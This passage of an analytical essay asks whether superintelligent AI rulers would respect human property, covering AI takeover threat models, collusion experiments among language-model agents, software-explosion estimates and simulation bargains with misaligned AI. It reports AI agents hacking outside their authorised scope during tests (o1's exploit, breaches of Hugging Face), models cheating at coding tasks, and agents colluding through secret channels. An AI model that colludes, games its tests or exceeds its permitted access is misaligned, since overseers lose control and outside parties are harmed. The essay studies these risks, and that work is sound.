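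Their finding about how the programs used each other's code bears more directly on property. The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage. After that they read it much less and relied more on how the opponent had played before. Assadi argues that fear of being next will keep restraining AIs as long as they predict one another's behaviour from past behaviour. These programs did so even though they could read each other's code perfectly. The evidence is weak, because simple tit-for-tat rules are already close to the best possible play in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents could still study their opponent's last program before writing a new one.

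When AIs cooperate, it may harm outsiders. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) covers two kinds of game, including one in which competing firms decide how much to produce. A standard prediction is that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own move. The language-model agents tended to cooperate instead when their instructions described several rounds and a game in which both sides could gain.

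When competing firms cooperate, they produce less and charge their customers more. For example, if two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 100 minus their total output, then in the Nash equilibrium each makes about 33 units, the price is about 33, and each earns about 1,110. If they cooperate, each makes 25 units, the price rises to 50, and each earns 1,250. In experiments, though, AI agents' behaviour depended on the instructions and the model, and some earlier studies found agents that played almost at random.

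*Colosseum* (2026) tested for collusion by giving two agents in a cooperative system a secret channel. The pair gained an advantage with 58% of the models under ordinary instructions, and with 79% when the researchers prompted for collusion. The exact percentages fit 11 and 15 models out of a sample of 19. If the channel had no effect, and gains and losses were equally likely, at least 11 of 19 models would show a gain about a third of the time, but at least 15 would do so only about 1% of the time. So the study is good evidence that models collude when prompted, but poor evidence that they do so unprompted. Other models acting as judges saw clear signs of collusion in only about 11% of the models with ordinary instructions. *Colosseum* treats the difference between 58% and 11% as hidden collusion, but there may have been little collusion to find.

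In none of these experiments could the agents seize one another's savings, so none of them tests the fear of being next directly.

### Ants that could clean a cafeteria

People who doubt that AIs would bargain with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, argues that this is because humans can't talk to ants, a problem AIs won't have with humans. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, she argues, such as clearing pipes, chasing other insects off crops and mending cracks. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Grace guesses that $5 a day would hire them, and that for this they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Humans can't take that work by force, and they don't buy it because they can't tell the ants what they want or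 that they would pay for it.

Grace admits that ants can do things people can't, while there may eventually be nothing people can do that AIs can't. Humans would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans. But she thinks even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could explain the deal to ants, they would gladly put a plate of honey in the garden in return for the ants staying out of the kitchen.

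That bargain would save the ants' lives, but it wouldn't respect their property. They would be evicted with a small payment, which they would accept because the alternative is poison. A ruler that wanted the teacher's land might make her a similar offer, and the price would depend on how much trouble she could cause by staying.

Filan pointed out that animals understand not wanting to be killed, but that this doesn't protect them, which suggests that communication isn't the whole explanation. Assadi objected that animals don't reciprocate. He told AXRP that chickens spare humans only because the chickens are weak, and that more people might be vegetarian if animals had a settled practice of not killing, though he said he had no idea what people would do in such a world. Filan also suggested that AIs might see humans the way humans see ants. AIs could have institutions as far beyond the joint-stock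 company as the company is beyond an ant, and might find it too much work to explain anything useful to people.

### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

Assadi replied that the human economy already contains such gaps. A man who sells ice cream on the beach almost certainly doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. Assadi thinks people can take part at whatever level they understand, as long as both sides started under the same property system, and that humans' grasp of basic ownership would be enough to keep them alive and make them rich.

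The comparison shows that one party can be far more sophisticated than another without robbing it. But the seller is safe because the police who would protect his cart don't work for Amazon, and because Amazon's managers and shareholders hold their own houses and cars under the same rules as he holds the cart. The teacher might have neither protection. If AIs ran everything, the police would be AIs too, and the two sides disagree about whether AIs would hold property under the same rules as the teacher.

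Filan and Assadi also discussed whether AIs would only be better than humans at coordination or would have something entirely new, as language once was. Filan thought it would be a crazy coincidence if humans already had every major advance of this kind. He thought the Amazon example showed that such leaps are rare, but not that none remain. His best candidate was the ability to accurately simulate someone else. Assadi answered that humans could be part of this, since AIs might train a model on a person's data or emulate her brain. They also considered acausal coordination, in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Assadi found this plausible between parties who know enough to simulate each other, but not between strangers. Humans would be safer if several leaps still lay ahead, because AIs that had made the last one would no longer fear being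 left out by others who made a later one.

But AIs might exclude humans even without a leap. They would make the effort to reassure one another because each could help or harm the rest. Even if the teacher were easy to talk to and simulate, and fully able to understand property, the AIs would still need a reason to want her agreement. They would have one only if some member of their arrangement stood to lose something by leaving her out.

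### Companies with both kinds of owner

Assadi expects that as AIs enter the economy, they will work with humans in the same organisations for a long period, because an AI can be far better than people at one task and worse at another that people find easier. He expects no single moment when AIs and humans face each other as two blocs. He asks why the world would then split into AIs and humans, when it could as easily split into rival coalitions that each contained both.

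A company might have AI managers, both human and AI shareholders, and a loan from a bank owned by AIs. The same bank might hold the mortgage on a teacher's house. If other AIs seized the house and cancelled her debts, the bank would lose money too. If humans held assets worth 10% of all wealth but owed 4% to AIs, the AI creditors would have a strong reason to object to other AIs seizing the assets and cancelling the debts. The AIs seizing the assets could win the creditors over by taking on the debts, but their gain would then be 6% of all wealth instead of 10%.

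Mixed ownership makes it more complicated to seize only human property, but it doesn't hide which property is human. Law already distinguishes humans from companies, and anyone with access to a share register could pick out the human names. The teacher would get more protection from AIs that would lose money if she were ruined, such as her bank, than from AIs that only own shares in the same company.

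Present law also draws a sharp line between AIs and humans, since it treats every AI as someone's property. Assadi thinks this makes "AIs against humans" a much more obvious division than it needs to be, and he points to slave revolts in which rebels killed free people indiscriminately. AIs would have less in common with one another if some were wealthy and others poor, and if some had human business partners.

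Some minds might not be clearly human or AI. Filan said he would count a digital emulation of a human brain as human. If a rule that protected only AIs' property excluded emulations, it could make enemies of minds that run on the same computers as AIs and may be nearly as capable. If it included them, the teacher could qualify by having her brain emulated, though the emulation might then have a stronger claim to her house than she did.

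## A single ruler with no rivals

A powerful AI might have some reason to leave the teacher's property alone if a bank held the mortgage on her house, if an ageing AI had savings to lose, or if a workforce of AIs might go on strike. None of these would protect her from a single system that can do everything by itself. Such a system faces no stronger machine and doesn't need anyone else to work or invest, as Assadi concedes. He writes that an AI that could kill everyone on its own and build nanotechnology within three days would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything".

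An earlier promise wouldn't restrain the ruler either if nobody could enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page from their book's online supplement, that an AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour.

The ruler might still fear better versions of itself that it later built, but only if it couldn't solve the alignment problem for them.

### How one system could pull ahead

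The best-known route to a single ruler is for an AI to improve its own software so quickly that nobody else can catch up. In Davidson and Eth's model, this depends on whether software doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles (*r* > 1).

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of total effort takes a year. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If *r* is 1, the software has also become twice as efficient, so twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips and the second doubling takes another year. If *r* is 2, four times as many researchers do twice the work, so the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three, and so on. If *r* is 0.5, only 1.4 times as many researchers can run, so the second doubling takes about 17 months and each later one takes longer.

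The table continues this example until the software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. It also shows how far ahead the leader would then be of a rival following the same path six months behind.

| *r* | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Leader's software compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2,500 years | almost the same |
| 1 | 10 years | 1.4 times as efficient |
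| 1.2 | 5.3 years | 3 times as efficient |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 80 times as efficient |

An *r* above 1 therefore isn't enough to produce a single ruler. A rival could make up for its worse software with three times as many chips if *r* is 1.2, but would need 80 times as many if *r* is 2. The rival might also steal the leader's discoveries, or catch up once the leader reached the limits of what software can do, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop the rival.

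The evidence on *r* is poor. Assadi puts the most trust in the lowest estimate, which comes from computer chess, because the research group Epoch had a continuous record of changes to the chess engine Stockfish. Other estimates use rough measures of research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded by British universities. In fields outside AI with good data, such as soybean yields, *r* is typically below 1, but estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5.

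Rapid progress at AI companies doesn't settle the matter, even if AIs do much of the research, because the companies have also been adding chips and data, and *r* is about what better software could achieve without more of either. Progress that kept accelerating while a developer's supply of chips stayed fixed would be much stronger evidence for an explosion. If progress slowed whenever the supply of chips grew more slowly, despite a lot of extra AI labour, that would be evidence against one.

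Assadi's estimate of 5 to 10% is for a software explosion, not a single ruler. Several AIs might go through an explosion together, and a single ruler could form without an explosion. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls it "a hard call" whether one AI will dominate. One might win through a breakthrough, or several might combine.

Readers of a 2023 post by Soares debated whether there would be a single winner. One expected AI research to go from 20% automated to fully automated in a little over three years, and then to approach the limits of efficient software in about six months, but he still thought there could be up to an 80% chance of several competing groups. Another reader tried to reconstruct the argument for a single winner. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if engineers could match its efficiency, a million minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's would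 use about $1,000 of electricity an hour. He found this believable, but he hadn't seen anyone justify the final assumption that such a system would act as one agent rather than as a crowd of competitors copying each other's improvements. That assumption matters most for property, because competitors would have some use for rules about who owns what.

### Whether a low price is a reason to pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a single ruler whose makers failed to give it any respect for owners would spare Earth only if it had some other reason to want to. Many people expect it to spare Earth because Earth is such a small part of what it could have, but Yudkowsky objects that being able to give something up easily isn't a reason to do it. Giving up Earth's share of the Sun's light would be like the billionaire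 Bernard Arnault giving up about $77 of his $170 billion, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who could use it.

A ruler will spare Earth if it values doing so more than whatever it gives up. If it places no value on sparing Earth, it won't give up even a trillionth of its income to do so. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the ruler wouldn't have to choose between the Sun and the living things on Earth, since it could use both for energy.

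A ruler might instead want so little that it never needed Earth. Yudkowsky doubts that companies will build such an easygoing system, because they profit from AIs that persist with hard problems. His example is o1, a 2024 model from OpenAI. In a hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left open by mistake, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret text o1 was looking for. An AI that persists like this at a set task can still have a goal that it finishes. But if even one of a ruler's many desires is open-ended, the ruler will always have a use for more energy. Yudkowsky also points out that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that isn't lazy.

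The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath Soares's post that an AI was unlikely to be completely indifferent to people. He thought even a tiny amount of concern would be enough for it to spare them, because doing so would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He didn't claim that a completely indifferent AI would spare anyone.

Most of that loss comes from delay. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth fit for humans would delay the ruler by closer to a month than a year. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. In a month, the ruler would then lose about one part in 60 billion, within Christiano's range. The loss would seem much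 larger to an impatient ruler that cared mainly about what it could do this year.

Christiano points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they're fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be just as messy, and thinks there are many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it.

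Yudkowsky would answer that there are too many things to care about. If Arnault gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he reached three billion causes, so any particular cause would probably get nothing. But humans would not be a random cause to the ruler, because they would have built it, probably trained it on their own writing, and dealt with it before it took power. The ruler is therefore more likely to have some preference about humans, though it could easily be one they would hate. Christiano lists a dislike of humans among the reasons an AI might kill them.

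Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation of people instead of keeping the originals, and he counts that as killing them. He also thinks making an AI care about us even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano replied that Soares had never given a plausible argument for such confidence. Soares said his post was only about what an indifferent AI would do, and that he hadn't thought much about the rest.

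They mostly agree about indifferent rulers but disagree about how likely a ruler is to be indifferent, and nobody has good evidence on that. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, then lowered the estimate to about a third and eventually to 20%.

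Christiano's reasons also cast some doubt on the idea that people are safer with many AIs. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a war between AIs, in which each side would have to industrialise as fast as possible and couldn't take care with Earth. A secure single ruler can accept a month's delay. Although it has less reason than a group of rivals to respect the teacher's property, it may also have less reason to kill her.

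A single ruler would still face the danger Filan raised, that people might build a rival AI. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all. Christiano replied that an advanced civilisation could make humans almost harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and another commenter thought that even several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources. If they are right, this danger gives the ruler little reason to kill anyone, but it is still a reason to take every data centre and chip factory, the most valuable assets behind the teacher's fund.

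### What slight concern would leave people with

Christiano's argument is about survival, and it is weaker when applied to everything people might own. If three galaxies are one part in five billion of what the ruler can reach, the total is about 15 billion galaxies. A ruler that cared enough to give people a billionth of that would give them 15 galaxies' worth of resources, vastly more than Earth has. But if each of the 8.3 billion people alive had a claim to a galaxy, as the teacher does, the ruler would have to give up more than half of the total to honour those claims, even though it could save everyone's life with a tiny fraction of that.

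Once the ruler had decided to leave Earth alone, it would give up little by letting her keep her house. Her shares are a harder case because, early on, the companies in her fund would own most of the machines the ruler needed to expand. Leaving those companies to their shareholders would mean giving up a large part of what it had at the time.

Concern for people can also work against property. A ruler that cared equally about everyone would want to feed both the teacher and a neighbour who owns no shares. It would have no reason to favour her for having invested, and might well take some of her wealth to help him. She would do somewhat better if the ruler cared about what people want, since most people badly want to keep their homes. But many people want what others have, so the ruler would have to choose whose wants to satisfy.

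One reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI that learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings. It would then leave existing people alone, even if it would never have chosen to create them. This kind of concern comes closer to a right. It would probably protect the teacher's body, and perhaps her home if the ruler understood boundaries as people do. But the same reader thought humanity might still end up with only a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence.

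Humans under a single superintelligent ruler might be in a similar position to elephants in a wildlife reserve. Rangers may care a great deal about the elephants and defend them from poachers, but they also build the fences, move animals between parks and decide how many the land can support. The elephants get food and space but have no say in whether the reserve stays open.

### Judges the ruler can't see

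An indifferent ruler might still behave well if it thought someone more powerful was watching. Matolcsi turns this idea into a plan. He imagines that humanity, or a civilisation much like it, succeeds at alignment somewhere and comes to control a large part of the universe. That civilisation then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, detailed enough that a young AI can't tell them from reality. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does.

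To pass the test, the AI has to prevent anyone from building dangerous rivals, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators give it ten planets in the outside world if it passes, but the most it can expect if it fails is a server to run on.

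A misaligned AI in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in a test. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible. By sparing Earth, it would give up one planet if its world is real but gain ten if it is in one of these simulations. It should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is more than 1 in 11. An AI that minded the delay would need a much larger reward, because it would lose a quarter of a galaxy by waiting even a month. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators work out how much each AI minds and offer more than that. He thinks the rewards would still total less than one ten-millionth of the simulators' resources.

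Matolcsi was answering an earlier post in which Soares argued that decision theory wouldn't save humanity. Soares had pointed out that people today couldn't build a convincing simulation, and that nobody can get half a universe by offering less than half of one in return. Matolcsi's plan avoids both problems because a far more advanced civilisation would run the simulation and ask for only one planet.

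Soares objected that there might be too few successful civilisations to supply the resources the new plan needs. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. Suppose humanity fails here, and 75 separate coin-flip events would all have had to go differently for it to succeed. There would then be about 4 × 10²² failed Earths for each successful one. Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they couldn't obtain one star for each failed Earth.

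Matolcsi thought success was much more likely than that, and pointed out that the branches needn't have split recently. Fifty years ago, a few chance events could have changed who was born and who ended up working on AI. Soares agreed that 75 changes would very likely be enough if they could start that far back, but objected that the survivors would then be less like us and would have many more doomed worlds to choose from. He also expected competing offers, since an AI in some other branch might offer the ruler a better deal to turn its last planet into staples.

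Other commenters doubted that the survivors would hand over the reward once they were safe. One compared a promise made now to a child vowing to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures, then ignoring the vow as an adult. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. That seems right for some people, and the plan needs only a few. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, and use them to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore humans. Matolcsi thought people would outbid it, because most of the resources would go to the reward, and some people would give up far more than one planet to save an Earth.

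The plan seems to depend most on the ruler's beliefs about who is likely to be simulating it. If it can think of many possible simulators who want different things, it has no particular reason to please the ones who like humans. Matolcsi admits this could happen, but thinks a successful humanity would stand out as the most likely simulator. He also allows that an AI might dismiss the idea, or kill a large part of humanity while taking power because winning quickly mattered more to it than the reward.

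If the plan worked, it might protect more property than slight concern would. Matolcsi wants the ruler to interfere with life on Earth as little as possible, which would leave human courts and land registers in place. The teacher could keep her house, sell it or sue a neighbour over it. In Hohfeld's terms, she would have claims against other people but no immunity against the ruler, except whatever it had written into its own code. Her fund would shrink, because the ruler would have to stop anyone else from building advanced AI. She would lose her galaxy, because the plan lets the ruler take everything beyond Earth. Matolcsi's rewards are also for preserving lives and freedom rather than property. He would still give two planets to an AI that preserved only part of humanity, or that killed everyone but kept their minds running in a virtual world.

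The judges might be distant agents rather than simulators. In his reply to Soares, Christiano mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere in the universe. If the ruler spares its makers, that is some evidence that distant agents who reason the same way will do something it values in return. Christiano thought this was enough for an AI to care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares said the idea had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. Even if the reasoning holds, it covers only what evolved civilisations widely care about. Survival is an obvious candidate, but private ownership is not, since many human societies have managed with very little of it.

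The ruler might also fear being next if it expects to meet an older, stronger civilisation that could punish it for robbing its makers. But Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, so the two might not meet for tens of millions of years. The older civilisation would then have to rely on the ruler's own records, or inspect its mind, to learn how it had treated people. Even if that civilisation cared whether the ruler had killed its makers, it would have less reason to care whether they had kept receiving their dividends.

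## A ruler built to keep the law

An indifferent ruler would have little reason to keep paying the teacher's dividends, even if it let her live. But AI companies train their models to obey the law, and most of what the teacher owns exists because of law. If that training still guided a superintelligence, it would leave her house and her fund alone, as an honest cashier leaves the till alone, and she wouldn't need to fight, trade or strike to keep them.

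### A third kind of ruler

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the possibility of a superintelligent ruler built to keep the law in a comment under "On Owning Galaxies", an essay which argues against the idea of trading shares for stars.

The essay gives two reasons why such buyers will be disappointed. The first is that property always rests on force, whether the owner's or a state's, and a superintelligence would have more force than anyone. An executive who had aligned such a system to himself wouldn't step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him, and a system with its own aims would care no more about that right than he did. The second is that a system with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

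Alexander agreed that a misaligned AI would leave everyone with nothing. He also accepted that an AI aligned to the moral good might redistribute all wealth, but he thought such a system would be very hard to build and that companies had no reason to try. He saw a strong possibility of a third kind of AI, one that follows the intended spirit of its model specification, or "spec", the document in which its developer states how it should behave. Alexander guessed that specs will continue to require AIs to serve their users, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company and defer to a board that can change some of the commands.

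Those are the instructions you would give a good remote worker, and Alexander doubted that developers would have time to change their approach between building AI remote workers and building superintelligence. Policymakers would then ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely and follow the advice. The new order would grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

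If he is right, the essay's point about force is much weaker. Property already depends on police who could rob any homeowner they protect. Its security depends on how the strongest party behaves, so the essay needs a separate argument that a superintelligence wouldn't behave lawfully.

Alexander offered this as one scenario among many. Another commenter who took it seriously still gave a probability of more than 90% to outcomes in which a superintelligence ignores property rights. He gave only about 1 or 2% to a future in which the winning company's shareholders divide its AI's power.

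### What the specs ask for

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with "root" rules at the top that no developer or user can override. Most of these rules prohibit models from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, violating laws or undermining the ranking itself. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that an earlier version also had a top-level rule about complying with applicable laws. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rules on law.

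Alexander's guess about redistribution also fits what OpenAI has written. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. A ruler built this way wouldn't take the teacher's shares merely because it thought the result would be fairer.

Anthropic leaves its models more room for judgement. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 treats the rule of law as one of many values to weigh. It also sets a few absolute limits, including one against helping anyone, even Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. A ruler trained this way might decide that some seizures of property were justified, but helping someone take everything would break an absolute limit.

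Neither company wrote its document for a ruler, who would have to enforce property rights as well as respect them. "On Owning Galaxies" points out that OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and argues that this contradicts the hope that AIs will uphold property rights. It isn't quite a contradiction, since an AI can obey the law without enforcing it on others, but the difference matters to owners. If workers occupied Jennifer's steel factory, a model that followed OpenAI's spec wouldn't help them do it, but it also wouldn't remove them unless someone with authority told it to. Removing them might also hurt someone, and OpenAI wants models to do nothing when two root rules conflict, so Jennifer could end up owning a factory she can't enter.

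Courts and governments would therefore still have to give the orders. The humans who command the AI would be the real rulers, and the teacher's property would depend on them. A legislature could also change the law to properly authorise a seizure, and a law-abiding AI would presumably carry it out, so her immunity would be no stronger than it is today.

Such an AI would do even less to protect the teacher's claim to a galaxy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies, and no existing law gives a private person title to a galaxy, so an AI that scrupulously followed present law would have no property right of hers to protect there.

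### Whether the training would last

Developers train a model on a spec by having people or other AIs judge how well its answers fit the document, then making the approved behaviour more likely. "On Owning Galaxies" argues that a model trained this way may not understand the spec deeply, and may not want to follow it even if it does. Most of the training examples are requests to a chatbot. A model could learn to handle those well and still have no settled attitude to property by the time it could take over a country's power stations.

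OpenAI accepts part of this. It writes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. It also says it usually writes the spec for behaviour zero to three months ahead. That is sensible for a product, but it means that nobody has yet written the rules a superintelligence would need. Alexander's point about time counts against him here, because if takeoff is too fast for developers to change their approach, it may also be too fast for them to write and test new rules about governing.

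Some commenters thought present models had already failed the test, because they cheat at programming tasks. Alexander replied that he hadn't claimed models were fully aligned, only that this was the kind of alignment they had so far. Another commenter suggested that models generally follow the spec but learn an exception for coding, because training rewards them when they cheat there. That explanation is plausible, but it isn't reassuring about property, because developers who reward an AI for results may teach it an exception wherever breaking a rule brings better results and nobody notices.

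More serious evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Also in July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. Anthropic later halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

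These tests called for hacking, so they are weak evidence of how the same models treat property in ordinary work, and Anthropic's cases were partly due to human error. Still, permission to hack one system does not extend to others. According to METR, the agents broke into Hugging Face because doing so helped them understand the test, much as Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to use people's atoms because they are useful. The developers could respond by stopping the training, but nobody could do that to a superintelligent ruler.

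Alexander's strongest argument doesn't depend on present models behaving well. No known form of alignment yet holds up in every situation, he wrote, but if people survive, somebody will have found one that does, and he saw no reason to think spec-following was less likely to succeed than the others. This argument is about which good outcome to expect and leaves open how likely any good outcome is. The commenter who raised the cheating thought survival was more likely to come from AIs that had picked up a general sense of goodness. The teacher might be safe under such an AI, but the essay's second objection, that a good ruler needn't respect old fortunes, would again apply to her shares.

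### Who can change the rules

If a superintelligence did follow its spec faithfully, whoever could amend the spec would control what happened to everyone's property. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change and a broad group from across the company approves the final text, but shareholders have no direct part in the process. The teacher's index fund may own a little of an AI company, but she has almost no influence over its spec. One commenter under the essay thought it was "basically nonsense" to expect control over an AI's values to follow share ownership, because most shareholders would be unable to affect those values during takeoff.

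Alexander discussed whether a chief executive could make himself the AI's only master. The executive could write this into a public document, but employees, shareholders and the government would object. Or he could publish one spec and secretly train the AI on another, but he would need help from the people who train and test it. Alexander compared him to a hospital director who wants the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. He also noted that several groups of OpenAI's alignment researchers had criticised their boss, quit and founded competitors, which suggests that they would make poor conspirators. The executive would also need a large enough lead that no other company or country could stop him.

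Others thought he was underestimating ambitious people. One commenter wrote that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, probably has even more control over who holds key positions in his company. Another imagined a plot made of harmless-looking steps, in which everyone agrees that the AI will obey the latest official version of the spec, and the executive makes sure that he can replace that version when the moment comes. A third asked why the conspirators would need to deceive their own company, since the whole company might agree to align the AI to itself at the expense of everyone else.

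The hospital comparison works best while many people have to cooperate. It gets weaker as AIs take over training other AIs, because fewer employees can then notice or refuse. Alexander answered that this only moves the problem back to whoever controls the AIs that do the training. Anthropic's instruction to refuse illegitimate power grabs could help at that point, because an insider would have to persuade the AI too, but one who can retrain the AI can try to remove the instruction.

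A small group is probably more likely to rule than a single executive. In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Alexander helped write, a committee of officials and company leaders controls the AIs. Money survives, and people with the right investments become enormously rich, but they always rank below the committee. Their property is real enough from day to day, but it lasts because the committee allows it to, as with Hume's creatures.

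The committee might keep shareholders' claims because it feels accountable to them, or because shareholding offers a ready-made way to decide who gets what. One of the essay's supporters doubted this, arguing that if insiders were going to defy the rest of humanity, the natural focal point would be an equal share for each insider. Suppose ten insiders together own 2% of the company. They would get 2% of everything if they divided it by shareholding, but all of it if they divided it among themselves, so each would do fifty times better on average. They would need a strong sense of duty, or a fear of someone outside the group, to divide it by shareholding.

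Alexander has described rule by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" of possibilities between annihilation and plenty for all. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he wrote that ordinary people would be fine even under oligarchs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander joked that the worst case would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He explained himself more soberly in *Open Thread 415*, where he called coups by AI executives a serious concern. However generous a donor is, the people who depend on him have no property right in his wealth.

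### What a good ruler would owe existing owners

Suppose a well-meaning ruler with the authority to reassign property has to decide between the teacher and her neighbour who owns no shares. If it takes the teacher's fund, she can fairly complain that she went without things for thirty years because the rules allowed her to keep her savings. People may also have let AIs take over partly because they were promised that their property would be safe. A ruler that broke this promise in its first year would struggle to convince anyone that it would keep others, such as the promise not to harm them. Any new distribution would also need a principle to justify it, and people disagree about principles, whereas anyone can look up who owns what.

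Luck is the main consideration on the other side. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, another of Alexander's posts, responds to an argument that existing inequality would become permanent. In that argument, AIs would do all the work, including starting companies, so nobody could get rich by effort. Everyone would get equally good investment advice from AIs and earn the same return. Someone who had forty times the teacher's wealth on the day this began would still have forty times as much a thousand years later, if both reinvested everything. People usually defend unequal wealth as a reward for work and an encouragement to invest, and neither defence applies once human effort makes no difference.

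A ruler could also honor the promise to the teacher without letting her keep a thousandfold gain that she neither caused nor expected. She saved for a comfortable retirement, and the ruler could still give her that. Trammell and Patel's proposed tax on capital would work roughly this way.

If the economy grew enough, the ruler could meet the neighbour's needs and leave the teacher with nearly everything. Alexander calculated in *Open Thread 415* that after hundredfold growth, $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million. To keep people without savings as well off as they are today, a society would need to redistribute only 1% of its wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. The calculation assumes that somebody makes the transfer and that whatever people need gets cheaper or more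 plentiful along with everything else, which may not be true of land.

However, the neighbour may not be the neediest claimant. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, considers AIs that could have good or bad lives. Some of these might be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more wellbeing from a given amount of resources than a human can. They resemble Nozick's utility monsters, except that engineers might build them. A ruler that gave resources to whoever would benefit most would then give nothing to the teacher or her neighbour. Equal shares wouldn't help people much either, because software is easy to copy. If a trillion digital minds each had the same claim as a person, 8.3 billion humans would together get about 0.8% of everything.

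Shulman and Bostrom compared three policies, which give humans all resources, none, or 0.01%, with the rest going to super-beneficiaries. The third policy produces about 99.99% as much total wellbeing as giving humans nothing. They suggested that it might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because such a world would be so wealthy. The compromise should therefore appeal to people who are unsure which moral view is right, and to parties who would otherwise fight over all the resources.

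How well a fixed share serves people depends on how far growth has gone.

| Growth of the economy from today | Humanity's 0.01% compared with all of today's wealth |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 1% |
| 10,000 times | the same |
| 1,000,000 times | 100 times as much |

If total wealth grew a hundredfold, the compromise would make people far poorer than they are now, although Alexander's hundredfold world would be rich enough to make everyone comfortable. A kind ruler would have to let humans keep a much larger share at first and reduce it as total wealth grew.

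This is a good argument for reserving something for humanity but a weak one for property rights. If humans owned everything at the start, the ruler would be taking 99.99% of it without paying. It would still have to decide whether to divide the rest equally or in proportion to existing holdings. With millionfold growth, the teacher would be rich either way. The shareholders who now own most would lose a great deal under an equal division, but it is hard to see why a ruler that had already disregarded 99.99% of their claims would owe them anything on the remainder.

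### How a sovereign ties its own hands

Owners will want assurance that a ruler won't reverse its decisions. English kings in the seventeenth century struggled to give their subjects that assurance. They forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, often repaid it late or not at all, and could dismiss judges who ruled against them. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying more than £1 million of debt. Lenders put little trust in his promises because he could break any of them.

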